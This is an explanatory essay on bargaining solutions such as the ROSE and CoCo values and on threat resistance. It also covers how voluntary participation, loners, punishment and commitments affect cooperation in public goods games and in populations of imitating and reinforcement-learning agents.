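4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. This leaves the original game. Bob has lost acts, so he gets at most 0, but he can still guarantee 0 by doing nothing. He therefore gets exactly 0, and by efficiency Alice gets 8.

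Threat resistance is the property that most distinguishes this result from the CoCo value. Someone who thinks destructive power should count in a bargain will reject step 2.

The equal split over doing nothing resists threats in this example, but the rule behind it can fail monotonicity, meaning that a player can end up worse off by gaining an option. Suppose the rule is to start from Bob's favourite act and divide the surplus equally. If Bob gains an act that gives Alice 7.9 and himself 0.1, it becomes his favourite. That leaves no surplus to divide, so his payoff falls from 4 to 0.1.

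When both players can act, the ROSE value depends on what each could extract by moving first. Suppose Alice commits to an act and Bob would then respond in whatever way is best for him. She can instead pay him just enough to choose the response with the largest total. The most she can gain this way is

s(A) = max [largest total Bob can produce − largest payoff Bob can get],

where she chooses her own act, or a random mixture of acts, to make the difference as large as possible. Bob's figure, s(B), is the same with the roles reversed. The ROSE value is then

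Alice: T/2 + (s(A) − s(B))/2

Bob: T/2 + (s(B) − s(A))/2.

The formula gives each player's average payoff when a coin toss decides who moves first, the first mover extracts as much as possible, and the other player gets the rest of T. In the example, s(A) is 8 and s(B) is 0, so the payoffs are again 8 and 0. A weapon that lowers the other player's payoff equally in every outcome lowers both terms inside the brackets by the same amount, so its owner gains nothing. Diffractor found a similar proof for this general formula, but thought the proof's axioms were not obvious enough to be fully satisfying.

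### Broken sprinklers and baked bread

The ROSE value removes the reward for inventing weapons, but it can reward people for making themselves less capable. If both neighbours have working sprinklers, their ROSE values are 3 each. If one sprinkler breaks, the neighbour who can still water gets 1, which is what they would gain from watering anyway. The owner of the broken sprinkler gets 5, which is 2 more than if it worked. Kalai and Kalai wanted their rule to avoid this incentive.

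Another objection is that the ROSE value can set prices too low for an honest baker to stay in business. Suppose Bob has already baked a loaf, which he can either give to Alice or throw away. Both acts are worth 0 to him, so under the ROSE value Alice gets the loaf for nothing, or for one cent to break the tie.

The reply is that Bob should make an agreement before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he can phone Alice first, and she will promise to pay $1.01 as long as the bread is worth at least that much to her. If there is only a 50% chance she will want it, she can promise to pay $1.01 regardless, or $2.02 only if she wants it. This gets more complicated if she might want the bread a lot or only a little, because Alice would prefer to pay less than the average in whichever case arises.

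This answers the worry about costs but not the worry about profit. If the loaf is worth $5 to Alice, it produces a gain of $4, of which Bob gets one cent. Under the ROSE value, no player gets more than the highest payoff they could reach without being paid, so someone whose only talent is helping others earns almost nothing from it. The reply also depends on an enforceable promise, because once Bob has baked the loaf, Alice can gain by renegotiating, much as the proposer can in the holdup game.

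### Conditional threats

Threat resistance covers only weapons that do the same damage whatever the other player does. Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value does not block conditional threats, which do damage only if the other player fails to cooperate. A player who moves first can choose an act that ruins every response except the one they want.

Diffractor argues that the loss from conditional threats is limited. If a threat would leave the first player 10 better off and the second 100 worse off, the second can pay 10 to prevent it and still end up 90 better off than if it were carried out. The threatener also moves first only half the time. But this argument keeps payments outside the game, so the threat cannot depend on whether anyone pays.

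The option to refuse protects a player much less if threats can lower the value of refusing. Suppose Bob names a price and can commit to not helping Alice unless she pays it. The table applies the two-player formula to what he might do if she doesn't pay.

| What Bob can commit to | s(A) | s(B) | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on payment | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Help if she pays, otherwise do nothing | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
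| Help if she pays, otherwise harm her | 8 | 28 | −6 | 14 |

In the second row, Bob can ask for up to 10, because paying that leaves Alice no worse off than no deal. After the cost of helping, he has 8. In the third row, he can ask for up to 30, because paying that leaves her with −20, the same as being harmed. Alice then does slightly worse than under the CoCo value, and each extra unit of damage again raises Bob's payoff by half a unit.

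The second row would solve the baker's problem. If Bob can refuse to hand over the loaf until Alice pays, the formula splits the loaf's $5 value equally and the price is $2.50. But in the formula, "no bread unless you pay" and "harm unless you pay" are both commitments that depend on payment. A rule that accepts the baker's condition and rejects the threat must identify which act leaves Alice where she would have been without Bob, and the payoffs alone are not enough to determine that.

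### The bomb that refuses to cooperate

Threats are harder to analyse with more than two players, because groups can threaten each other. Kalai and Kalai note that their formula does not extend directly to these games, since it relies on a zero-sum game between two sides. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* studies a model in which every set of players chooses a joint threat. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman define a value for any number of players that takes threats into account and equals the CoCo value when there are two.

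Such extensions often use the Shapley value. If players join a group one at a time, and each receives the amount by which joining raises the group's worth, a player's Shapley value is the average amount they receive over all possible orders of joining. Diffractor first extended the ROSE value this way, treating the group and everyone outside it as two large players.

This version fails in an example with several housemates and a bomb, which counts as a player. If the bomb explodes, it and the housemates all get 0. If it does not, it gets −1 and the housemates get much more. The bomb can therefore guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but everyone together would do far better if someone paid it the 1 it loses by not exploding.

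When some housemates are in the group and others are outside, those on the bomb's side bear the cost of keeping it quiet. The bomb therefore lowers the group's value by 1 when it joins. Its contribution is 0 only if it joins first or last. With nine housemates, this happens in a fifth of the orders, so the bomb's Shapley value is −0.8. The value approaches −1 as the number of housemates grows.

The bomb can do better by refusing, so it explodes and everyone gets 0. A solution that gives a player less than its maximin value can therefore destroy a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone.

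Diffractor repaired the rule by no longer treating groups as single players. The final version still puts the players in a random order, but each one keeps its own power to demand payment. Each player commits to an act, foreseeing how all later players will respond and what they would have to be paid to respond differently. The player then receives the amount it adds to what the players up to that point can extract from later ones. A player's ROSE value is the average of what it receives over all the orders.

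The bomb can now ask later players for payment even while cooperating with earlier ones, so it no longer becomes a burden to whichever side it joins. Diffractor proves that every player gets at least its maximin value in every order, so the bomb gets at least 0 and has no reason to explode. With two players, the new version gives the same result as the earlier formula.

### When a veto protects Alice

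Alice can veto any deal with Bob, because he cannot take her money without her consent. But the veto does not stop him from harming her. It protects her only if she can leave before he can harm her and he cannot reach her afterwards.

Suppose she can leave before Bob acts, which gives both of them 0. Her maximin value then rises from −20 to 0. In the zero-sum game behind the CoCo value, she would now leave instead of accepting a difference of −19, so v is 0 and the CoCo value gives each of them 4. If leaving instead leaves her with −6, perhaps because she has to move house, the threat point is −6 for her and 0 for Bob.

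| Alice's position | Her maximin value | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot leave before Bob acts | −20 | −5.5 and 13.5 |
| She can leave first at a cost of 6 | −6 | 1 and 7 |
| She can leave first at no cost | 0 | 4 and 4 |

The ability to leave is worth 9.5 to Alice in the last row, even though she never uses it. It raises the value of refusing, which Bob's threat lowers. If leaving reduced her payoff by more than 8, the CoCo value would again make her worse off than if she had never met Bob.

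Timing matters as much as cost. If Bob can harm Alice as soon as he sees her packing, or can follow her wherever she goes, her payoff from leaving is −20 and the first row applies. Refusing some of the time, as in the randomised policies for unfair offers, could remove his reason to threaten her, but each refusal might leave her with −20 instead of just losing her the gains from a deal.

If Alice cannot leave in time, she can still weaken the threat. Under the CoCo value, she gains half a unit for each unit she takes off the damage or adds to Bob's cost of causing it. A lock that costs her 1 and reduces the damage from 20 to 16 raises her payoff from the deal by 2, so she should buy it. Bob has the same incentive to spend money on a way around the lock, and neither expense adds to the 8 they have to share.

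## Voluntary participation and the evolution of cooperation

Leaving helped Alice because it gave her a payoff that Bob could not reduce. In a group, the right to stay out can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on what people get if they do. A neighbour who refuses to help pay for a street light can still walk home under it, but someone who stays at home while the others go fishing gets no share of the catch and has only what they can earn alone.

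### When outsiders enjoy the good anyway

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Nadia could put up a street light. It would be worth 1 to each of them and cost 1.5 in total. Each first decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to join a group to pay for it. The members then build the light if it is worth more to them together than it costs, and share the cost equally. One member alone would not build it, because the cost of 1.5 is more than the 1 it is worth to that member.

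| How many of the others join | Ruth's payoff if she joins | Ruth's payoff if she stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If all three joined, each would gain 0.5, but any of them could then gain 1 by staying out. In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the others indifferent. If each of the others joins with probability p, joining is worth

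2p(1 − p) × 0.25 + p² × 0.5 = p/2

to Ruth, and staying out is worth p². These are equal when p is 1/2. At least two people then join half the time, so the light goes up half the time. Each person expects 0.25, half of what full participation would give.

There are also three equilibria in which exactly two people join. Each member gains 0.25 and would get nothing by leaving, because the other would not build the light alone. The outsider gets 1 and would get only 0.5 by joining. These equilibria are efficient, but everyone would prefer to be the outsider. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since one person joining alone would change nothing.

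In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) used a two-stage game of this kind to challenge the Coase theorem. The theorem holds that voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear, everyone has full information and there are no transaction costs. Dixit and Olson argue that bargaining is fully voluntary only if people can also decide whether to take part. Outcomes in their game ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient equilibrium.

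Even a small cost of attending can keep everyone away. Suppose the light costs 1.98 and attending the meeting costs each member 0.02. Ruth now does better by staying out whatever the others do. She is better off by 0.02 if neither joins, by 0.01 if one joins and by 0.68 if both do. The same is true of Omar and Nadia, so nobody joins, although the light would be worth 3 to them in total.

Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, notes that in Dixit and Olson's mixed equilibrium, an efficient outcome becomes less likely as the number of people grows. If six neighbours could share the original light, each would join with about 18% probability, and the light would go up only about 28% of the time.

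Hong and Lim (2016) ran the game in a laboratory in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*. The outcome fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting subjects talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate on the efficient outcome.

### Refusing to join and paying later

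Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, discuss two objections to Dixit and Olson. The first is that nobody can keep outsiders from using a good like the street light, so the theorem's condition about property rights does not hold. The second is that the game has efficient equilibria, and it is not clear why the players would fail to reach one. They respond with examples in which owners can exclude outsiders and no equilibrium is efficient.

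In one example, two families share an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A poorer one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. They do best by buying the good cable together, which gives each a gain of 8.

Suppose the first family refuses to contribute but can pay to be connected later, at a price that splits the value of the connection equally. The second family ends up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 if it buys the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 if it buys the poorer one, so it chooses the poorer one. The first family then gets 10, more than the 8 it would get by contributing. The second family could exclude the first, but this does not deter the refusal, because once the cable is in place, the second family does better by selling a connection.

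The example assumes that a family can commit to ignoring all offers until the cable is in place, and that a family that does so cannot make its own offer before then. Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that the second assumption is debatable. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later paper that uses a different model of negotiation, they found that all "consistent" equilibria are efficient when there are only two players. With more than two players and voluntary participation, all consistent equilibria can be inefficient, because some players stay out to benefit from an agreement among the rest.

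Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. In the street light example, a rule making all three neighbours share the cost would give each 0.5. All three would agree to it beforehand if they expected to play the mixed equilibrium, but not if one expected to be the outsider while the other two paid.

### When staying out pays a fixed income

The results change if outsiders get none of the benefits. In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) modelled a large population with three types of people. Cooperators join a group project and contribute to it, defectors join without contributing, and loners stay out.

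From time to time, N people drawn at random get the chance to play. Each loner takes a fixed income σ instead. Each cooperator puts 1 into a pot, which grows by a factor r and is then divided equally among the S people taking part. If nc of them are cooperators, the payoffs are:

- r × nc/S for a defector
- r × nc/S − 1 for a cooperator
- σ for a loner.

If only one person is willing to take part, there is no game and that person also gets σ. The model assumes that σ is above 0 and below r − 1, so a loner does better than someone in a group of defectors but worse than someone in a group of cooperators. People cannot choose their partners or react to what others do, and they don't need to know who defected.

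A cooperator gets back r/S for each unit they contribute. If r is 3, that is 1.5 in a group of two, 1 in a group of three and 0.6 in a group of five. A cooperator therefore gets back more than they contribute in a pair, but less in a group of more than three. The table shows average payoffs when each of the other participants is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector.

| People taking part | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
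|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Cooperators do better in pairs, even though a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group. Each cooperator adds to its own group's pot, so cooperators are in better groups on average. Two cooperators who meet get 2 each, while two defectors get nothing. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Hauert and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten and an r of 5. One group has eight cooperators, who get 3 each, and two defectors, who get 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who get nothing, and eight defectors, who get 1 each. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

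### Why the three types cycle

Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners in the population. A defector's average payoff is

Pd = σzᴺ⁻¹ + r × x/(1 − z) × [1 − (1 − zᴺ)/(N(1 − z))].

The first term covers the case in which the other N − 1 people are all loners. In the second, x/(1 − z) is the share of cooperators among people willing to play, and the expression in square brackets is the average of (S − 1)/S, the proportion of a group that consists of other people. A cooperator's average payoff is

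Pc = Pd − 1 + (r/N) × (1 − zᴺ)/(1 − z) − (r − 1)zᴺ⁻¹.

A cooperator contributes 1 and gets back r/S, and the term beginning with r/N is the average of that return. The last term removes the case in which nobody else joins and there is no game.

Hauert and colleagues use N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1 in several of their simulations. With these values, cooperators earn more than defectors once loners make up more than about 46% of the population. Each type can then displace another:

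1. When most people cooperate, a defector in a group with four cooperators gets 2.4 and the cooperators get 1.4, so defectors spread.
2. When most people defect, participants get close to nothing and loners get 1, so loners spread.
3. When most people are loners, the few groups that form are mostly pairs. Cooperators then earn more than defectors, and more than loners too once enough of the participants cooperate, so cooperation spreads again.

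As cooperators become more common, groups grow and defecting becomes profitable again.

The third step works fully only if r is above 2. In a pair, a contribution returns r/2 to the contributor, so if r is 2 or less, no group size makes a contribution return more to the contributor than they put in. The population then consists mostly of loners, with brief bursts of cooperation. If r is above 2, the population circles around an equilibrium where all three types earn the same. Setting the three payoffs equal shows that cooperators make up σ/(r − 1) of the participants at that point. With the values above, that is half, and the population is about 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors.

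Whether the cycle lasts depends on how people learn. The result just described assumes that people occasionally compare themselves with a random person and, if that person earns more, copy them with a probability proportional to the difference. If people always copy someone who earns more, simulations also show lasting oscillations. If they instead switch to whichever strategy would currently earn the most, the oscillations die down and the population settles into a stable mixture of strategies.

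### Cooperation without higher average payoffs

Hauert and colleagues found that when r is above 2 and people copy in proportion to payoff differences, cooperators, defectors and loners all earn an average of σ over time. Each type's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. For loners, who always earn σ, this rate is σ minus the average. Their share returns to its starting value over a full cycle, so the rate must average zero and the population's average payoff over the cycle must be σ. The shares of cooperators and defectors also return to their starting values, so both types average σ as well.

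With an r of 3 and a σ of 1, everyone would get 2 if all cooperated. If everyone had to take part, defectors would take over and everyone would get 0. The right to stay out raises the average from 0 to 1, but everyone would also get 1 if the joint project didn't exist. The paper's title refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is.

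The result does not hold when people interact only with their neighbours. Hauert and colleagues also placed their players on a square grid, where each played with the eight people around them and copied more successful neighbours. Cooperators could then form clusters that kept them partly separate from defectors. When everyone had to take part and σ was 1, cooperation survived only if r was above about 3.9. With loners, it survived whenever r was above 2. Above about 4.2, loners died out and cooperators did well without them. But at low values of r, cooperation survived even though the average payoff fell below σ, so the population would have been better off without the joint project.

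### Testing the cycle with people

*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) tested the model with 280 first-semester biology students in Germany, split into 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six members of a group, and each of them could take €1.25 or join the game. Those who joined could then contribute €1.25 or nothing, without knowing how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided the result among everyone who had joined. Choices were anonymous, but all 14 students saw the totals after each round.

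For the first seven rounds, the experimenters displayed false results, showing mostly loners to six groups, mostly cooperators to eight and mostly defectors to six. In the eighth round, the most common real choice was on average the one the model predicts: cooperating after loners, defecting after cooperators and staying out after defectors. The experimenters displayed the true results for the remaining 50 rounds, and the most common choice changed in the predicted order significantly more often than in the reverse order.

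The next table compares the model's equilibrium with what the students did.

| | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that were to stay out | At least 42% | 33% |
| Share of participants who contributed | 38% | 43% |
| Cooperators' average payoff | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Defectors' average payoff | €1.25 | €1.46 |

The students stayed out less often than predicted, and those who took part contributed slightly more often. Defectors earned significantly more than the loner's €1.25, but cooperators did not. The students therefore gained little from the game on average, as the model predicts.

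The experimenters used false displays to control what each group saw, which makes the experiment a good test of how people respond when one type is common. It is weaker evidence that volunteering increases cooperation, because all 20 groups could stay out. The conclusion that they cooperated more than usual therefore depends on a comparison with other experiments, in which contributions typically fall to almost nothing after several rounds.

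Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, studied two ways voluntary participation might help cooperation in a one-shot public goods game. Cooperative people might choose to join with each other, or the threat that a partner will leave might discourage free-riding. Only the threat of leaving increased contributions. In the loner model, by contrast, nobody can respond to a particular partner, and cooperation recovers because groups become smaller.

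### Adding punishment

Cooperation in the loner model keeps collapsing because defectors can always exploit a population of cooperators. Fining defectors could prevent this, but whoever imposes a fine gives up part of their own payoff. A person who contributes and leaves the fining to others does better than one who imposes fines, so it is hard to explain how punishment first becomes common.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, proposed that the right to stay out solves this problem. They added a fourth type, punishers, who contribute and then pay 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on each defector in their group. In their main example, five members of a population of 100 were invited to each game, r was 3 and σ was 1. Players tended to copy those who earned more, and very occasionally one switched to another type at random.

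If everyone has to take part, punishment cannot spread from a single punisher among defectors. In a group with four defectors, the punisher contributes 1, gets back 0.6 and spends 1.2 on fines, for a payoff of −1.6. The four defectors get −0.4 each, and defectors elsewhere get 0. Among loners, however, a punisher has nobody to fine, and when two punishers meet, each gets 2, while the loners get 1.

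The table gives the approximate chance that a single newcomer's type takes over the whole population. A newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would have a 1% chance.

| Existing population | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 8% |
| Defectors | Loner | 25% |
| Loners | Cooperator | 7% |
| Loners | Punisher | 7% |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 1% |

Each time loners take over, punishers are as likely as cooperators to replace them. Defectors soon take over a population of cooperators, but a population of punishers lasts much longer. A defector in a group with four punishers gets 2.4 and loses 4 in fines, so defectors cannot spread. Cooperators can replace punishers only by chance, because the two types behave identically and earn the same when there are no defectors. Once enough punishers have become cooperators, defectors can return and the cycle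 starts again.

Over the long run, the population spends the following share of its time dominated by each type.

| Version of the game | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, without punishers | 39% | 13% | 48% | – |
| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 100% | – | 0% |
| Voluntary, with punishers | 14% | 5% | 9% | 72% |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine loners | 24% | 8% | 28% | 40% |

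The last row shows that fining people for staying out reduces cooperation. Contributors of both kinds dominate 64% of the time, compared with 86% when punishers leave loners alone. Punishers who fine loners reduce their own payoffs while they are still rare, and their chance of taking over a population of loners drops from 7% to 0.5%. Fining cooperators for failing to punish makes little difference, because punishers, cooperators and defectors are rarely all present at once.

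The results for the compulsory game depend on new types appearing only rarely. If people often switch types at random, some defectors are always present. Punishers then keep fining them, and cooperators have less chance to spread and undermine the punishers, so punishers can prevail even when nobody can stay out.

Hauert and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people could choose between a group that allowed fines and one that did not. They came to prefer the group with fines, though most took a few rounds to do so. Joining that group makes sense for contributors, since someone who accepts the risk of a fine probably does not plan to free-ride.

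### Who can punish whom

In the 2007 model, only contributors can impose fines. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, cite experiments in which people who do not contribute punish those who do. When Rand and Nowak allowed every type to punish any other, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and antisocial punishment was common under a wide range of conditions.

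This could happen in the previous example if loners fine anyone who contributes. In a sample with two cooperators and three such loners, each cooperator earns 2 from the game and pays 3 in fines, leaving it with −1. Each loner spends 0.6 on fining the cooperators and keeps 0.4. The cooperators now do worse than the loners, so they can no longer spread among them. Loners who don't fine contributors may later replace those who do, since the two types earn the same while nobody contributes. Cooperation could then return, but this recovery is much less reliable.

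In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) replied that the result depends on loners taking part in punishment. If loners can neither fine others nor be fined, punishers who contribute can again become established, even if defectors can fine contributors. Defectors who fine contributors still get nothing from each other, so loners can replace them, and punishers or cooperators can then replace the loners.

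Whether it is better to assume that loners can harm participants depends on the situation. Someone who gathers mushrooms instead of joining a hunt may not meet the hunters again that day, and so have no chance to harm them. A villager who stays out of an irrigation scheme could still damage the channels. A loner who does that is doing more than opting out, and the original argument for voluntary participation no longer applies.

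In *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?*, Mathew and Boyd (2009) object that punishers can spread from small numbers only under special assumptions about the joint activity, including that people who opt out do not share in its benefits.

Suppose each contribution of 1 still produces 3, but the benefit is divided among all five people in the sample, whether they take part or not. A contributor then gets back only 0.6 from their own contribution, however few people join. If two people contribute and three stay out, the contributors get 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 each, while the loners get 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 each. Neither cooperators nor punishers can then become established in a population of loners. As with the street light, people stay out to benefit from what others provide.

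The loner model also requires small groups to be productive. If a hunt needs at least four hunters to succeed, two cooperators in a population of loners get nothing for their effort. The model therefore describes small fishing trips or joint business ventures better than flood defences. It does not apply at all where nobody can stay out, and Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example.

### Promises that people can walk away from

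Another possible solution is for people to promise to cooperate before they play. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) studies what happens when they can make such a promise and still leave. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If either player leaves, both get σ, which is between 0 and 1.

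Before the game, each player decides whether to accept a commitment. It takes effect only if both accept, and it then reduces each player's payoff by ε. Nothing forces them to keep it. A strategy specifies whether to accept, what to do if the commitment takes effect and what to do if it does not, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies. Song and Han calculated how often each would occur in a population of 100 in which people tend to copy those who earn more.

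Players accepted commitments somewhat more often when they could leave, unless the payoff for leaving was so high that the game itself was unattractive. But they rarely cooperated afterward. Even a very small commitment cost brought the rate of cooperation close to zero, and most players left the game instead. The promise does not change the payoffs, so a player still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Leaving also gives a higher payoff than mutual defection.

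The loner model helps explain why the option to leave does not restore cooperation here. In that model, loners make groups smaller until contributors get back at least as much from their own contributions as they put in. A two-player game cannot get any smaller, and in Song and Han's version a player's payoff from cooperating is always 1 lower than from defecting.

Song and Han then added an institution that gives a reward u to players who keep their commitment. Under a strict rule, it rewards only those who cooperate. Under a flexible rule, it rewards anyone who does not defect, including those who accept the commitment and then leave.

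Both rules increased cooperation. With a σ of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough under the strict rule to make cooperation the most common behaviour. The reward can be less than the 1 that a player can gain by defecting, probably because players who defect against each other do worse than those who leave, and cooperators can then replace the leavers.

The strict rule produced more cooperation than the flexible one. Under the flexible rule, a player can accept the commitment, leave at once and collect σ + u − ε. As σ rises, more players do this and fewer cooperate. Under the strict rule, a higher σ reduces the number of players who accept the commitment and then defect, and cooperation stays high.

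More cooperation did not always mean higher welfare, which Song and Han measure as the players' total payoff minus the cost of the rewards. If σ is 0.9, two players who leave get only 0.1 less each than two who cooperate, so the institution gains little by discouraging them from leaving. The flexible rule therefore gave higher welfare when the payoff from leaving was high and the budget for rewards was small. When commitments were more expensive, the strict rule did better over a wider range of conditions. But if commitments were expensive enough, players could cooperate most of the time and still have a negative total payoff, which is worse than if they had all stayed out.

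## Learning agents that can refuse or leave

In the loner model, people copy others who earn more. Researchers have also simulated agents that use reinforcement learning, meaning they learn from their own rewards and don't need to know what anyone else earns. This can change the effect of a right to refuse, because an agent can discover for itself when refusing earns it more.

### Two ways of learning

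Many of these studies use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of the situations it can be in and the actions it can take in each. Every entry is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After acting, the agent corrects the entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and an agent's estimate for cooperating is 4. It cooperates and receives 2, and its highest estimate for any action in the next situation is 5. The reward plus the discounted estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, so the estimate for cooperating moves a tenth of the way from 4 to 6.5, which makes it 4.25. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but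 it sometimes tries another in case that turns out to be better.

Policy gradient methods directly adjust the agent's probability of taking each action, without using the table of estimates. Actions followed by higher rewards become more likely.

Either kind of learner might be able to stay out of a game or leave a partner. Staying out gives an agent a fixed income whatever the others do. An agent that leaves a partner gets another one, so the value of leaving depends on who else is available and how they behave.

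### Staying out for a fixed income

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid. In every round, each agent started a public goods game with its four nearest neighbours. Contributions grew by a factor of r, as in the loner model. In one version, agents could also stay out and receive a payoff of 1.

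Each agent saw only whether its neighbours included more cooperators than defectors, fewer, or the same number. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor was 0.9, and agents chose at random 1% of the time. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues simulated agents that copied more successful neighbours.

| How agents choose | Can they stay out? | Value of r above which cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
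| Copying neighbours | No | 4.59 |
| Q-learning | No | 3.29 |
| Q-learning | Yes | 2.02 |

The Q-learners formed no obvious clusters of cooperators, unlike the agents that copied their neighbours. An agent surrounded by defectors earns nothing by defecting too, and Zheng and colleagues argue that agents who value future rewards sometimes cooperate to avoid getting stuck in that position.

When the Q-learners could stay out, most did at first, because staying out gave the highest payoff. Defectors almost disappeared, and cooperating then gave a higher payoff than staying out. In the end, cooperators coexisted with loners, the agents who stayed out, and defectors never made up more than about a fifth of the population. When agents copy their neighbours instead, the three types replace one another in waves across the grid, but these waves did not appear among the Q-learners.

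The threshold of 2.02 is close to the lowest possible. In a group without defectors, a cooperator earns the maximum of r − 1, which is more than the loner's income of 1 only if r is above 2.

The design may have made cooperation easier by letting an agent play alone and keep the whole pot when nobody else joins. In the model by Hauert and colleagues, that agent would get the loner's income instead. Here, a cooperator surrounded by loners gets r − 1 and faces no dilemma, because its contribution benefits nobody else. The threshold might have been higher if the game had required at least two participants.

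As the project's productivity, r, rose from 2.13 to 2.50, cooperators became less common and defectors more common, while the share of loners stayed at about half. Zheng and colleagues found that agents in this range wavered between defecting and staying out, which made their neighbours' future rewards harder to predict. In this range, valuing future rewards more did not always increase cooperation, although it did at other values of r.

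The payoffs may explain why the decline ended at r = 2.5. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour gets 4r/5 − 1. This is more than the payoff of 1 for staying out only if r is above 2.5, so above that value an agent can do better by cooperating even with a defector in the group.

Cooperation also required a learning rate low enough that agents did not quickly forget past experience, and a discount factor high enough that they gave weight to future rewards. When either condition was not met, defectors still remained rare, because agents who could not sustain cooperation stayed out.

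*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes related work in which Q-learners saw only their own previous action. Loners again led to stable cooperation when r was high, so the effect does not depend on watching the neighbours. The review also reports that loners can promote cooperation between reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma. In Song and Han's model, by contrast, agents copied each other and most left instead of cooperating.

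It is unclear which kind of learning describes people better. According to the review, imitation could explain about 62% of strategic choices in behavioural experiments, and other kinds of learning may explain the rest.

### Why leaving a partner can help or hurt

The freedom to change partners can push offers towards equal shares, but its effect on cooperation is less obvious. Suppose Ruth and Omar play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3, so each gets 2 if both cooperate. If neither can leave, Ruth can answer a defection by defecting in later rounds, which gives Omar a reason to cooperate. If players can leave, Omar can defect once and go before Ruth retaliates, but Ruth can also leave, so he can't exploit her for long.

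Suppose a whole population plays this way and nobody knows how a new partner has behaved before. If everyone cooperates from the start, each player gets 2 a round. But a player who defects, leaves and defects against the next partner gets 3 every round, so a population in which everyone starts by cooperating cannot last.

New partners can prevent this by defecting in their first round together and cooperating afterwards. Suppose each partnership has a 20% chance of ending after every round, even if both players want to stay. If both follow the rule, their partnership lasts five rounds on average and each player averages 1.6 a round. A cheat could defect in the first round, as the rule requires, then defect again in the second and leave. The partnership reaches a second round 80% of the time, so the cheat averages 2.4 per partnership. These partnerships last 1.8 rounds on average, so the cheat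 averages only 1.33 a round.

One opening round of defection may not be enough to deter cheating if partnerships tend to be short. If a partnership has a 60% chance of ending after each round, the cheat averages 0.86 and the others 0.80 with one opening round of defection. With two, the cheat averages 0.31 and the others 0.32, so cheating no longer gives an advantage. Economists call these opening rounds the trust-building phase, in which the players build trust by staying together despite the defections.

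Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, tested the overall effect of leaving in simulated populations of 100 agents. The agents inherited strategies, with occasional mutations, from others that had earned high payoffs, and did not learn during their lives. A strategy could be any set of rules for cooperating, defecting or, in some simulations, leaving.

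Cooperation was on average 42% higher when agents could leave than when they could not, and it was never lower for any combination of benefit and expected partnership length that Graser and colleagues tried. They caution that the 42% figure depends on the range of benefits, which ran from 1 to 6 times what a cooperator gave up.

To see why leaving helped, they compared two strategies that defect in the first round and then cooperate. If the partner defects after the first round, one stays and defects for the rest of the partnership, while the other leaves.

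When defectors are rare, staying with a defector and never cooperating again punishes it more than leaving does. The defector gets nothing if its partner stays, but can exploit someone else if its partner leaves. Leaving works better when defectors are more common. Cooperators who find each other stay together, so most of those looking for partners are defectors, and they mostly meet each other. Graser and colleagues show that leaving does better than staying wherever cooperation would eventually win.

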